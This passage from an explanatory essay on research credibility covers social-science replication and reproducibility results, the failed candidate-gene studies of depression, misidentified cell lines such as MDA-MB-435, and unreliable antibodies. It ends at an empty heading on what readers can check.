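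Any yes-or-no criterion counts near misses as failures. Seven of the 18 economics experiments failed to replicate, but Colin Camerer, one of the researchers, said in Retraction Watch's *More than half of top-tier economics papers are replicable, study finds* (2016) that only four clearly failed. The other three showed large effects that fell short of statistical significance.

The best criterion depends on the purpose. The 49% figure is reasonable to use for someone who only needs to know the direction of an effect. But some uses, such as predicting what a policy would achieve, also require the effect's size, and for these the confidence-interval criteria, which fewer than four in ten papers passed, are more relevant.

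### What a failed replication shows

A replication can miss a real effect by chance. Tyner and colleagues guarded against this with large samples, which gave the replications a median power of 99.6% to detect effects as large as the original ones. But original effects are often exaggerated. If the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with 545 people would miss it about 35% of the time. The 49% figure therefore probably understates how many papers had found some real effect, though many of those effects would be very small.

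The replication may also differ from the original in a way that matters. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which features of Obama mattered to the original claim, and the original theory may not specify them. Calling the new study a replication assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the remaining differences are unimportant.

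To reduce this risk, the teams obtained the original materials where they could and registered their plans in advance. Before each study began, independent reviewers checked its design, as did at least one original author if any agreed to take part. These precautions make a careless replication less likely, but they can't rule out a difference from the original study that nobody noticed.

The results give some evidence about how much hidden differences matter. Such differences should make some effects larger and others smaller, but in 80% of papers the effect was smaller in the replication. Selecting lucky results would produce this one-sided shrinkage. Hidden differences would produce it only if the original researchers tended to choose conditions that made their effects strongest, which some may have done.

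The significant results in the opposite direction are harder to explain by chance. If an effect does not exist, about 2.5% of replications should be significant in the opposite direction, well below the 9.7% that Tyner and colleagues found. Some relationships may reverse between times or populations, or the original study or the replication may have had a flaw that biased its result.

Which explanation is right may not matter much to a reader who wants to apply a finding. A claim that holds only under conditions the researchers did not know about will mislead people who use it elsewhere, much as a false claim would, and in both cases they cannot see the error.

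### Most papers came without their data

Reproducing a published number should be far easier than replicating a finding. For *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) searched for the data behind 600 papers and emailed the papers' authors when they could not find it. They obtained the authors' data for 24% of the papers. For another 38 papers, they found original sources, such as a public survey, that they could use to try to rebuild the dataset.

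SCORE researchers tested 143 papers and reproduced 54% precisely, with every number they checked matching. They reproduced 74% at least approximately, allowing effects to differ by up to 15% and p-values by up to 0.05. The tolerance for p-values is generous, since a result could still count as approximately reproduced if its p-value rose from 0.03 to 0.07 and it was no longer significant.

Success depended heavily on what the authors had shared. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the teams did best with the authors' data and code, reproducing 77% of papers precisely and 91% at least approximately. They did worst when they had to rebuild the dataset from its sources, reproducing 11% precisely and 38% at least approximately. Papers often leave out how the authors prepared their data, as Brodeur's teams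 had found when they started from raw data.

A failed reproduction does not prove that the published number is wrong, because the team may have used a different version of the data or misread the description of the analysis. But some published analyses do contain mistakes. Brodeur, whose Institute for Replication does similar checks, told The New York Times that "sometimes the coding errors are crazy".

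If every paper that Miske and colleagues could not test counted as a failure, the approximate reproduction rate would fall to 17.5% (105 of 600). That would be far too pessimistic as an estimate of how many papers report their results accurately, but it is the share the project could confirm. Readers can find coding mistakes when authors share their data and code, but for most of these papers the data are missing, so readers can't tell whether the numbers are right.

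### When several analysts use the same data

Before SCORE, researchers had little comparable evidence on how much results depend on the analyst. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (2024) found only three suitable papers in the social sciences, covering five hypotheses. In SCORE, Aczel and colleagues took one claim from each of 100 studies and gave each claim, with the original data, to at least five analysts. Each analyst chose the method they thought best and reported a single main result.

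Among the reanalyses whose effect sizes could be compared with the original, 34% produced a Cohen's d within 0.05 of the original value, and 57% produced one within 0.20. Conclusions were more stable than effect sizes. Analysts reached the same conclusion as the original paper in 74% of all 504 reanalyses, found no effect or an inconclusive result in 24%, and found an effect in the opposite direction in 2%.

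All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims. If every reanalysis had the same independent 74% chance of agreeing, five analysts would all agree only about 22% of the time, so disagreement must be concentrated in certain papers. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for nearly half of the experimental claims, compared with fewer than a third of the observational ones. Experiments leave analysts fewer decisions to make because the researchers control what varies.

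Analysts working with larger samples were no more likely to match the original result. A large sample reduces chance error, but the analyst still has to decide what to measure and which variables to control for. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert were also no more likely to match the original result.

The 74% figure may make the literature as a whole look more reliable than it is. Aczel and colleagues could include only studies whose data they could obtain, and they dropped those that had failed a reproduction attempt. The analysts also had the original papers, which may have led some to use the same methods, although others may have wanted to find something new.

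Anyone with the data, possibly including a language model, can do this kind of check without a laboratory by trying other reasonable analyses and seeing whether the conclusion changes. But a disagreement doesn't show which analysis is right. Settling that takes new data, and Aczel and colleagues suggest repeating the competing analyses on data from several replications. If one method finds the effect every time and another never does, the choice of method explains the disagreement, but the implications are very different if the methods disagree in no consistent pattern.

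### Judging a finding by one sign

Passing one of these checks does not strongly predict passing the others. Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, found correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between the three kinds of check. They warn that the correlation between robustness and reproducibility is probably inaccurate, because papers that failed reproduction were less likely to enter the robustness study.

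Other possible indicators of credibility did worse, with a median absolute correlation of 0.08 with the three checks. If half of all papers replicated and half carried some sign of quality, a correlation of 0.30 between the two would mean that 65% of papers with the sign replicated, against 35% of those without it. With a correlation of 0.08, the figures would be 54% and 46%, so a reader who relied on the sign would do only slightly better than chance.

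The weak relationships make sense, because each check catches different errors. Reproduction catches mistakes in code and reporting, but a result that arose by chance can still pass, since the same analysis of the same data gives the same numbers. Economics had the lowest replication rate of the six fields but nearly the highest reproducibility rate. Education had the highest replication rate and the lowest reproducibility rate, though both of its estimates rest on few papers.

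Using all the signs as a checklist would create another problem. In Brown (2026), *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust*, Brian Nosek, the director of the Center for Open Science, criticises a 2025 US executive order for treating principles of good research as requirements that a study must meet in full. He argues that governments could then use almost no research and would rely on ideology and intuition instead. A reader would do better to weigh several signs together, as SCORE's human forecasters did when they predicted about three-quarters of replication results correctly.

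### Have reforms raised replication rates?

Since the 2015 project, more psychologists and other social scientists have begun sharing data or preregistering their studies, which means recording the analysis plan before seeing the results. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes this as a "credibility revolution". But SCORE cannot show whether newer findings replicate more often, because its sample ends in 2018. Tyner and colleagues found no significant trend in replication between 2009 and 2018 (p = 0.14), but with only about 16 papers per year they could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The Center for Open Science says only that the reforms "might" have made newer findings more repeatable.

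The evidence is better for reproducibility. Among the 62 journals in SCORE, the proportion that required authors to share data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% by mid-2025. Over the same period, the proportion that required code rose from 23% to 47%, and the proportion that checked reproducibility before publication rose from 3% to 19%. In an early version of the results, Miske and colleagues obtained data for 16% of papers from journals with none of these rules, and for 66% to 100% of papers from journals with at least one. Of the papers they could test, they precisely reproduced 40% of those from journals with none of the rules and 65% to 72% of those from the others. The rules may not explain the whole difference, since they were most common in economics and political science, where researchers may also have been more in the habit of sharing.

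Sharing data does not guarantee that others can reproduce the results. *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* examined 25 psychology articles from 2014 and 2015 that had earned a badge for sharing data. The team could reproduce the results it checked in only nine articles (36%) without the authors' help, and in another six with it. Unclear descriptions of the analysis caused most of the problems, and the remaining discrepancies did not appear to affect the original conclusions.

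Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration to reduce the exaggeration of effects, because researchers can no longer pick the most impressive analysis after seeing the data. They do not expect it to reduce disagreement between analysts. A researcher who registers one reasonable analysis in advance has still not tried the others, which might give a different answer.

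## Candidate genes for depression: a large literature that was wrong

A claim can be wrong even when many papers support it. Careful readers look for such support because any single paper may be wrong, but in the genetics of depression it would have misled them for about twenty years. Researchers published hundreds of studies testing whether a small set of genes was linked to depression. Most reported positive results, and several meta-analyses supported them. When geneticists tested the same genes in hundreds of thousands of people, nearly all the effects disappeared.

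### How the literature grew

In the 1990s reading DNA was expensive, and researchers could afford to examine only a few genetic variants at a time. They therefore ran candidate-gene studies, in which they picked a gene whose function suggested a role in an illness and checked whether one version of it was more common among people who were ill. For depression, the obvious candidate was the gene for the serotonin transporter, the protein that common antidepressants block. 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of DNA that helps control this gene, comes in a long version and a short version. The short version lacks 44 letters and makes the gene less active.

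Early reports linking the short version to depression did not replicate consistently. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues suggested that this was because the variant mattered only under stress. Their study of 847 New Zealanders found, as *Depression research* describes, that people with the short version were more susceptible to depression after stresses such as losing a job or divorcing. When a gene changes how strongly an experience affects people, geneticists call it a gene-by-environment interaction.

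Other researchers built on the idea. Scott Alexander's essay *5-HTTLPR* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) puts the total at 450 studies. Some linked the variant to activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain that processes negative stimuli, and others to insomnia, Alzheimer's disease and proneness to nostalgia. A meta-analysis of 15 studies concluded that it affected how well antidepressants worked (p = 0.0001). Companies used the gene in tests, costing up to $2,000, that were supposed to show psychiatrists which drug to prescribe. Alexander compares this work to an explorer claiming to have seen unicorns and describing their life cycle and diet.

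Meta-analyses seemed to confirm the main claim. Karg and colleagues combined 54 studies in 2011 and found an interaction between 5-HTTLPR and stress with a p-value of 0.00002. Three years later another team combined 81 studies and, according to *The serotonin theory of depression*, got a p-value of 0.0000009. Other genes seemed to be linked to depression too. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that by 2013 researchers had tested almost 200 genes for such a link, and that meta-analyses had found significant results for seven of the 26 genes they covered.

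### Testing the claims in hundreds of thousands of people

As reading DNA became cheaper, geneticists no longer had to guess which genes mattered. In a genome-wide association study, they test millions of variants across all the chromosomes. A million tests at the usual 5% threshold would give about 50,000 false positives, so they require a p-value below 0.00000005, which takes enormous samples to reach.

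These studies showed that thousands of common variants each contribute very slightly to depression. In a study of about 480,000 people, the variant with the strongest evidence had an odds ratio of 1.044, meaning that each copy raised the odds of depression by 4.4%. A study would need about 34,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Yet the median sample in studies of gene-by-environment interactions from 2000 to 2009 was 345 people. A study that size would have about a 6% chance of getting a significant result, compared with 5% if the variant had no effect. About a fifth of those significant results would point in the wrong direction.

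Genome-wide studies should have easily found any common variant with a large effect. But defenders of the older research could point to two gaps in those studies. The standard technology reads single-letter changes in DNA and does not directly measure a missing stretch like the one in 5-HTTLPR. Most large studies had also looked for direct effects of genes, not interactions with stress.

Richard Border and colleagues closed both gaps in 2019. They identified 18 genes that researchers had studied for links to depression at least ten times, registered their analyses in advance, and used samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They inferred each person's version of 5-HTTLPR from neighbouring DNA, a method that was right at least about 92% of the time when they checked it. They also tried several definitions of depression and several kinds of adversity, including childhood abuse, trauma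 in adulthood and poverty. Chabris et al. (2011) had explained the logic of such a test for genes linked to intelligence, arguing that true associations should mostly replicate in much larger datasets and false ones rarely should.

For the most studied variants, Border's team used a significance threshold about 60,000 times easier to pass than the genome-wide one. No interaction between a variant and adversity passed it. One variant, in the gene COMT, had a significant direct effect, but each copy changed the severity of symptoms by less than 2%. As a set, the 18 genes had no stronger association with depression than other genes. Five of the seven genes that had significant results in meta-analyses were among the 18, and none of those five passed the threshold.

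The data were good enough to detect real effects. Childhood abuse raised the odds of depression by 66%, with a p-value below 10⁻²⁰⁰. The interaction between abuse and 5-HTTLPR had an odds ratio of 0.99. The team also took the 16 strongest variants from an earlier genome-wide study and tested them in new people. Three were significant, within the two to seven they expected given the test's statistical power.

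The gene DRD2 remains a possible exception, since it was significant in one large sample but not in the other. The study tested only depression, so it does not directly refute the claims about insomnia or the amygdala. Alexander argues that it still casts doubt on them, because single genes usually matter less than people think, for insomnia as much as for depression. He also doubts that the variant affects how well antidepressants work, since the only reason to expect this was its apparent link with depression.

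### What readers could have known from the papers

Eight years before Border's results, Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller had examined all 103 candidate gene-by-environment studies published in psychiatry between 2000 and 2009. Of the 47 studies that tested a new interaction, 45 (96%) reported a significant result, but only 10 of the 37 comparable attempts to replicate an earlier one (27%) succeeded.

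Getting 45 significant results from 47 new hypotheses was suspicious in itself. Even if every hypothesis had been true and every study had had 80% power, the chance of at least 45 significant results would have been only about 1 in 450. The actual power was far lower. Taylor and Munafò (2016), in *Triangulating meta-analyses*, estimated it at 17% for the significant studies of 5-HTTLPR and stress. With that power, only about eight of the 47 studies would have found a significant result, even if every hypothesis had been true. The rest must have appeared because failures went unpublished, because researchers analyzed their data flexibly, or both. Researchers had plenty of flexibility because, as *I Just Ran a Thousand Analyses* points out, they can often define the gene, the environment and the outcome in several ways.

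The replications were suspicious for a different reason. Larger studies detect real effects more often than smaller ones, but in Duncan and Keller's data the success rate fell as samples grew:

| People in the replication | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 9 | 6 (67%) |
| 200 to 600 | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| More than 600 | 11 | 1 (9%) |

These replications covered several genes and disorders, so differences between the hypotheses might explain part of the pattern. A simpler explanation is that publication bias was strongest against small studies. In a passage quoted in the blog post *miles to go…* (1boringoldman, 2011), Duncan and Keller calculate that a failed replication needed a sample about six times as large as a successful one to be published on its own. They warn that meta-analyses with very loose rules for including studies are "virtually guaranteed to find positive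 results".

Two earlier meta-analyses had included only studies that closely matched Caspi's, and neither had found an interaction. Karg's meta-analysis included any study of the variant, stress and depression, with stressors ranging from childhood abuse to medical internships. The studies measured such different things that Karg's team could not average their effect sizes, so it combined their p-values instead. Taylor and Munafò explain that this method tests whether *all* the null hypotheses are true, so a significant result does not show that the effect is general. When Karg's team applied its method to the studies in the two earlier meta-analyses, it found nothing significant either.

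Readers could also have checked what the strongest studies found. Taylor and Munafò list the p-values that went into Karg's result, and the three smallest come from studies that Duncan and Keller counted as failed replications. All three results are significant, but none is the result Caspi reported. In one study, the variant interacted with sexual abuse but not with the overall measure of childhood adversity. In another, the effect appeared in women and reversed in men. In the third, the effect depended on both hurricane exposure and low social support.

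More elaborate statistics helped less. Taylor and Munafò examined the distribution of p-values in the 23 significant studies, the approach Simmons and Simonsohn later used on power posing. They found no sign of selective reporting and weak evidence of a real effect, though that evidence was sensitive to removing the smallest p-values. They concluded that the evidence for the interaction was weak but that their test was not definitive.

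By 2011, a reader with no laboratory could have established that this literature was untrustworthy, and some specialists did. Hewitt (2011) wrote in a *Behavior Genetics* editorial, *Editorial Policy on Candidate Gene Association and Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction Studies*, that many findings of the previous decade were probably "wrong or misleading". But no reader could have worked out from these papers which variants do affect depression, because the researchers had measured only the few they had picked. Nor could a reader have proved that 5-HTTLPR had no effect, because studies with 6% power produce nearly the same results whether or not a small effect exists.

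Access to the underlying data would have helped more. A 2018 meta-analysis of 51 published studies found a significant interaction, with an odds ratio of 1.18. In the same year, Culverhouse and colleagues asked research groups to contribute their original data, regardless of what they had found, and analyzed all of it the same way. The odds ratio was 1.05, and the confidence interval (0.91 to 1.21) was consistent with no effect.

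### Why counting papers misleads

Independent errors tend to cancel out. If one study overestimates an effect by chance, another will probably underestimate it, so the average of 100 studies has a tenth of the random error of one. But averaging more studies does not reduce an error that they all share.

Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of being true, and a study has an 80% chance of a positive result if the idea is true and a 10% chance if it is false. A positive paper then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which is what Kane and Kimmelman estimated for preclinical research. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the field has a shared flaw, such as journals that accept only positive results, which makes every published study positive whether or not the idea is true. The table gives the probability that the idea is true after different numbers of papers, all positive.

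| Positive papers, with no negative ones | If errors are independent | With a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 32% |
| 2 | 88% | 41% |
| 3 | 98% | 38% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 18% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 11% |

If the studies might share a flaw, the probability that the idea is true never rises above 41%, and it falls after the second paper. Even if the idea were true, twenty studies without the flaw, each with 80% power, would all succeed only about 1% of the time, so a perfect record is much more likely to come from the flaw. After twenty papers, the reader has learned almost nothing about whether the idea is true. A few published failures would have made the successes more believable.

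The candidate-gene studies often shared samples and assumptions, as well as a bias towards positive results. *Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment*, a review of 315 papers on gene-by-environment interactions, found that 219 of them (70%) used samples that also appeared in other reports. Two papers about the same people can repeat the same sampling error. Researchers also shared an assumption about which genes were plausible, and many tested 5-HTTLPR against whatever they already studied, such as parenting, stress hormones or the amygdala. To an outsider, several separate lines of research seemed to have converged on the same gene.

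### The defenders' replies

The most substantial objection to Border's study was about how it measured stress. Vrshek-Schallhorn, Corneau and Starr (2019), in *Large Sample Sizes Cannot Compensate for Mismeasured Environments in Gene-by-Environment Research*, argued that a few yes-or-no questions cannot replace a careful interview. They cited an estimate that questionnaires capture only 16% of the variation in stress that interviews measure. They added that different kinds of stress can interact with the same variant in opposite directions. Some variants may also make people more sensitive to both good and bad environments, so the effects cancel out unless researchers measure the environment accurately. *Conceptual Issues in Psychiatric Gene-Environment Interaction Research* had made a similar point against Duncan and Keller.

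In *Measurement Error Cannot Account for Failed Replications of Historic Candidate Gene-by-Environment Hypotheses* (2019), Border, Johnson, Evans and colleagues tested the first objection by simulation. They added enough error to the measures of both stress and depression to match the 16% figure, and still had more than 90% power to detect an interaction with an odds ratio of 1.26, modest by the standards of the earlier literature. They replied to the second objection that opposite effects would rarely cancel exactly, so the variant should usually still show some average effect. If the effects did cancel exactly, depression scores would vary more among people with one version of the gene than among those with another, and they found no such difference.

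This reply rules out effects as large as those claimed in the early studies, but it does not rule out much smaller interactions. The early studies were too small to detect such interactions, so finding one now would not show that the original evidence was sound. The complaint about questionnaires also applies to much of the older research. Vrshek-Schallhorn and colleagues themselves write that researchers had largely abandoned simple checklists of stressful events until interest in gene-by-environment interactions brought them back.

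Border and colleagues see a pattern in these defences. After the direct effects of the candidate genes failed to replicate, researchers proposed that the effects depended on stress, and after the interactions with stress failed too, that they depended on the type of stress. Any of these refinements could be true, but each new condition gives researchers another way to find a significant result by chance and makes the claim harder to test in existing large samples.

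Researchers have continued to refine the hypothesis. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 22 studies, found an interaction with chronic stress (an odds ratio of 1.43) but not with acute stress (1.01). Border's team had already tested socioeconomic deprivation, a lasting form of hardship, and found no interaction that passed its threshold. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a review from June 2026, concludes that a large and dependable interaction of this kind is statistically unlikely, though not impossible, for any single common variant.

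Other reviewers still present the older results as sound. *Molecular Mechanisms of Depression*, from November 2025, describes Karg's 54 studies as strong evidence that the short version raises the risk of depression under stress. It mentions two meta-analyses that found no interaction, and attributes the disagreement to which studies were included and how they measured stress.

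## Misidentified cell lines and antibodies that miss their target

Selective reporting left a statistical pattern in the candidate-gene literature that careful readers could notice, but faulty materials usually leave no such pattern, even when many laboratories get the same result. Cell lines and antibodies have both caused this problem on a large scale.

### How one cell line replaces another

A cell line is a population of cells that can grow indefinitely in the laboratory. Most human cells eventually stop dividing, but some, usually from tumours, do not. Researchers freeze these cells, send them to colleagues and buy them from cell banks, so laboratories worldwide can experiment on the descendants of one patient's cells. The best-known line is HeLa, which began with cervical cancer cells taken from Henrietta Lacks in Baltimore in 1951. In the early years, laboratories passed stocks to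 one another informally, often in thermos flasks wrapped in newspaper, according to *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*.

HeLa cells grow unusually fast, so a tiny contamination can take over a culture. Suppose a shared pipette carries one HeLa cell into a flask of a million slower cells. If HeLa cells double every day and the others every two days, HeLa will make up half the culture after about 40 days and more than 99% two weeks later, while the flask still has its old label. In 1967 Stanley Gartler reported that HeLa had taken over 18 supposedly different lines, and Walter Nelson-Rees later raised the number to more than 40. Many colleagues reacted with disbelief and resentment.

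Laboratories now identify human cell lines by counting short tandem repeats (STRs), a method also used in forensics. STRs are places in human DNA where a short sequence of letters repeats several times in a row, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. Everyone inherits one copy of each place from each parent, and the two copies might have different counts, such as six and seven. Counting the repeats at eight or more places gives a list of numbers that two unrelated people almost never share.

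The International Cell Line Authentication Committee (ICLAC), a group of volunteers, keeps a register of lines that have failed such tests. The *Register of Misidentified Cell Lines* (2026) contains 608 lines, 560 of which have no known authentic stock. HeLa is the contaminant in 145 entries, and 73 lines come from a different species than the one claimed. Sometimes the problem affects most of the lines available for a disease. *Genetic Profiling Reveals Cross-Contamination and Misidentification of 6 Adenoid Cystic Carcinoma Cell Lines* tested six widely used lines of a salivary gland cancer. Three were HeLa, one was a bladder cancer, one came from a mouse, and one came from a rat.

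### How many papers used the wrong cells

Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, searched for articles based on the 451 cell lines that the register then listed as having no authentic stock. They counted an article if it cited the paper that introduced the line or named the line in its title, abstract or keywords. They found 32,755 articles, a little under 0.8% of all research on cells. Other researchers had cited these articles more than 500,000 times. Horbach and Halffman read random samples and found that 6.5% of the articles did not belong, which would leave about 30,600.

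The true number is probably higher. Many papers name their cell lines only in the methods section, which the search did not cover. Horbach and Halffman also dropped ambiguous names such as "WISH", and they could not count contaminations that nobody had discovered.

*Cell line authentication* describes a more direct check. A journal examined 4,138 human cell lines in 747 manuscripts submitted over three years and found that 216 of the lines (5.2%) were misidentified. This is a minimum, because authors supplied valid test documents for only three-quarters of the lines. The manuscripts used between five and six lines on average, so the share with at least one misidentified line could be several times higher.

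A wrong label doesn't always make the conclusion wrong. Researchers introduced ALVA-31 as a prostate cancer line in 1993, and in 2001 others found that it was PC-3, another prostate cancer line. Findings about prostate cancer in general may still hold despite that mistake. But one team repeated its ALVA-31 experiments in PC-3 cells to check that the effect didn't depend on the cell type, unknowingly testing the same line twice. A reader would have counted the two results as independent support.

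Exposing a cell line as misidentified often fails to stop people from using it. Horbach and Halffman found 20 articles that used ALVA-31 after 2001, but only two articles from that period mentioned the misidentification. They also looked at a group of lines introduced as thymus cells that later proved to be liver cancer. Of the 15 most recent articles citing the original report, 13 used the lines, and all 13 still described them as thymus cells. *Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines* found that the use of HeLa-contaminated lines as models of a throat cancer kept rising after the official announcement of the contamination. Newer papers are therefore not necessarily safer, and 57% of the articles Horbach and Halffman counted had appeared since 2000.

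### MDA-MB-435: breast cancer or melanoma?

The cell line MDA-MB-435 supposedly came from a 31-year-old woman with breast cancer, whose cells researchers in Texas put into culture in January 1976. It grows quickly and spreads through the body when injected into mice, so many laboratories used it to study how breast cancer spreads and how to treat it. *Authentication of M14 melanoma cell line proves misidentification of MDA‐MB‐435 breast cancer* (Korch, Hall and colleagues, 2017) reports 1,205 publications from 1982 to 2016 that named the line in the title or abstract.

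A reader of those papers would have concluded that a drug slowing these cells might treat breast cancer, and that a gene helping them spread probably did the same in patients. Replication would have strengthened both beliefs. Korch and colleagues compiled 29 DNA profiles, from many sources, of MDA-MB-435 and lines that matched it. All 29 pointed to one donor, a man with melanoma (a skin cancer).

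The first sign of the error came in 2000, when researchers compared gene activity across a standard panel of 60 cancer lines and found that MDA-MB-435 resembled the melanoma lines. DNA tests then showed that it came from the same donor as M14, a line grown from a man with melanoma. One of the two labels had to be wrong, but the tests could not show which.

Defenders of the breast cancer label had two serious arguments. The first was that MDA-MB-435 cells can make proteins typical of breast tissue, and cancer cells sometimes switch on genes from another tissue, so active melanoma genes did not prove that the cells came from a melanoma. *Density-dependent lineage instability of MDA-MB-435 breast cancer cells* supports this side. The second was that the cells had two X chromosomes, as a woman's would. A letter published in 2009 therefore suggested that M14, which was supposed to come from a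 man, was the mislabelled line. By July 2017 other publications had cited the letter 159 times.

Korch and colleagues settled the question with frozen samples. The institute that held the melanoma patient's samples still had blood serum from 1973 and two vials of M14 dated 2 December 1975, seven weeks before anyone cultured MDA-MB-435. The table gives the number of repeats at seven of the DNA sites they tested. MDA-MB-435S is a variant that the line's originator deposited in a cell bank in 1982.

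| Marker | Patient's serum, 1973 | M14, 1975 | MDA-MB-435S |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH01 | 6, 7 | 6, 7 | 6, 7 |
| vWA | 16, 18 | 16, 18 | 16, 18 |
| D18S51 | 13, 17 | 13, 17 | 13, 17 |
| D3S1358 | 14, 16 | 14, 16 | 14 |
| D5S818 | 11, 12 | 11, 12 | 12 |
| FGA | 21, 26 | 21 | 21 |
| CSF1PO | 11 | 11 | 11, 12 |

The profiles differ slightly because cells lose pieces of DNA, and occasionally change others, over years of growth. To measure the match between two samples, Korch and colleagues doubled the number of values they share and divided by the sum of the number in each. Across all 16 markers, the serum has 30 values, MDA-MB-435S has 24, and they share 23, so the match is 2 × 23 / (30 + 24), or 85%. M14 matches the serum at 93%, and both figures indicate a common donor.

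The samples also explained the two X chromosomes. The patient's serum contained Y-chromosome DNA, but the M14 cells had lost nearly all of their Y chromosome by 1975. A fragment remained, attached to chromosome 22, and MDA-MB-435S had the same fragment. The two X chromosomes in M14 were identical at every marker tested, so the second was probably a copy of the man's only X.

Among 221 papers from 2013 to 2016 that named MDA-MB-435 in the title or abstract, 56% still described it as a breast line. Even a paper that reports a DNA test can mislead. *Histone deacetylase activity mediates acquired resistance towards structurally diverse HSP90 inhibitors*, a cancer study that used MDA-MB-435, acknowledged the doubts about the line's origin and confirmed the identity of the cells by STR profiling. But laboratories compare such a profile with the reference profile for the line of that name. If all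 known stocks of a line are misidentified, a match shows only that the laboratory has the same misidentified cells as everyone else.

### How researchers test an antibody

An antibody is a protein, originally from the immune system, that attaches to a particular target molecule. Researchers buy antibodies against the protein they want to study and make them visible with a dye or an enzyme, so a signal should mean the protein is present. In a western blot, they separate the proteins from broken-up cells by size, and the antibody marks its target as a band. In immunofluorescence, the antibody makes its target glow inside cells under a microscope. In immunoprecipitation, researchers use the antibody to pull its target out of a mixture. An antibody that attaches to the wrong protein can produce an equally convincing picture.

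Researchers can test an antibody by comparing normal cells with knockout cells, from which they have removed the gene for the target protein. These cannot make the protein, so any signal from them must come from something else. Ayoubi, MacDougall and colleagues (2026), in *A validated antibody toolbox for ALS research*, illustrate the method with antibodies against the protein galectin-1. For immunofluorescence, they dyed normal cells one colour and knockout cells another, mixed them in the same dish and added the antibody, so that both kinds of cell appeared in one image. An antibody passes if the normal cells glow at least 1.5 times as brightly as the knockouts.

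This work belongs to YCharOS (Antibody Characterization through Open Science), a programme in which academic laboratories test antibodies that manufacturers supply, and publish all the results. Ayoubi, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling of an antibody validation procedure enables quantification of antibody performance*, reported on 614 antibodies against 65 proteins, most of them relevant to brain diseases. More than half failed in at least one use. Success depended strongly on how the manufacturer made the antibody:

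| Type of antibody | Western blot | Immunoprecipitation | Immunofluorescence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyclonal (a mixture from an animal's blood) | 27% | 39% | 22% |
| Monoclonal (one antibody from a line of immune cells) | 41% | 32% | 31% |
| Recombinant (made from a known DNA sequence) | 67% | 54% | 48% |

Only 39% of the antibodies that manufacturers recommended for immunofluorescence worked for that purpose. After seeing the results, manufacturers withdrew 73 products and changed their recommendations for another 153.

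The newest results, from November 2026, cover 303 antibodies against 33 proteins linked to the nerve disease ALS. In western blots 80% detected their target, but only 44% of those tested worked in immunoprecipitation and 46% in immunofluorescence. The 80% appears to include antibodies that also attach to other proteins, so it may be little better than the 2023 result. In that study, 44% of the antibodies recommended for western blots detected only their target and another 35% detected it along with other proteins, for a total of 79%. The 46% may also be too high, because it leaves out proteins for which no antibody worked and the team could not tell whether the antibodies or the test conditions were the cause. Only Good Antibodies, a partner organisation that turns YCharOS data into recommendations, lists 1,617 tested antibodies against the products of 155 genes.

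### Papers that relied on failing antibodies

In the 2023 study, Ayoubi and colleagues also searched for publications that had used the antibodies they tested. They found 2,010 papers with western blots, of which 31% had used an antibody that failed. The figure was 35% of 105 papers for immunoprecipitation and 22% of 548 for immunofluorescence. They then read 112 papers that had used a failing antibody for immunofluorescence, and 98 gave no evidence that the antibody worked. They suggest that, if the sample is representative, 20–30% of figures in the literature come from antibodies that do not recognise their target. This estimate can only apply to figures based on antibodies, and the 65 proteins were not a random sample, because funders and companies chose them.

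An antibody that failed YCharOS tests may still have worked in some experiments. *Inadequate antibody validation places substantial numbers of animal and human tissue samples* (Biddle, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 760 papers that used any of the 97 antibodies that failed every YCharOS test. Only 120 of the papers showed any evidence that the antibody worked, and only 20 of those included a knockout test. In 15 of those 20, the researchers used mouse tissue, whereas YCharOS tested the antibodies on human proteins, so both results could be right. Some researchers may also test their antibodies without reporting it. In a survey of 107 antibody users, 72% said they had used at least one recommended validation method.

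The survey also suggests how one bad antibody can affect many papers. When choosing an antibody, 78% of respondents considered published data important, and the same share said so of previous use in their own laboratory. An antibody that has produced publishable pictures therefore attracts more users, whose papers make it look more trustworthy. As with the candidate genes, a reader who counts these papers as independent evidence will be too confident.

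### Cell lines that may never have existed

Some papers describe experiments on cell lines that nobody can trace. Jennifer Byrne, who studies errors in cancer research, explains in Retraction Watch's *Misspelled cell lines take on new lives* that her team came across the problem during an undergraduate's project on papers about the human gene miR-145. The team checked the names of the cell lines as well as the DNA sequences, and some of the names looked like misspellings of known contaminated lines.

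A misspelled cell line name is harmless if it refers to the real line, but some apparent misspellings are reported as separate lines. *Non-verifiable cell lines* (Richardson, 2024) describes a 2021 article on stomach cancer that reports results for BGC-823, MGC-803, BGC-803 and BSG-823. The first two are real lines, though contaminated. The other two names appear in no index of cell lines, yet the article gives each its own measurements.

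Danielle Oste, Byrne and colleagues identified 23 cell line names that they could not match to any known human line (*Misspellings or "miscellings"*, 2024). They examined 420 papers that mentioned at least one of eight of these names. In 235 of the papers (56%), the authors treated the name as a distinct line. The team found no publication describing how these lines were established. Some authors said they had bought the lines from cell banks, but the banks' online catalogues did not list them. Others mentioned STR profiles that the team could not find.

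Richardson acknowledges that the lines might still exist in some laboratory's freezer. He thinks it more likely that their names began as typing errors, which paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated or formulaic papers) then copied. Either way, nobody else can obtain the cells to repeat the experiments.

### What readers can check for themselves

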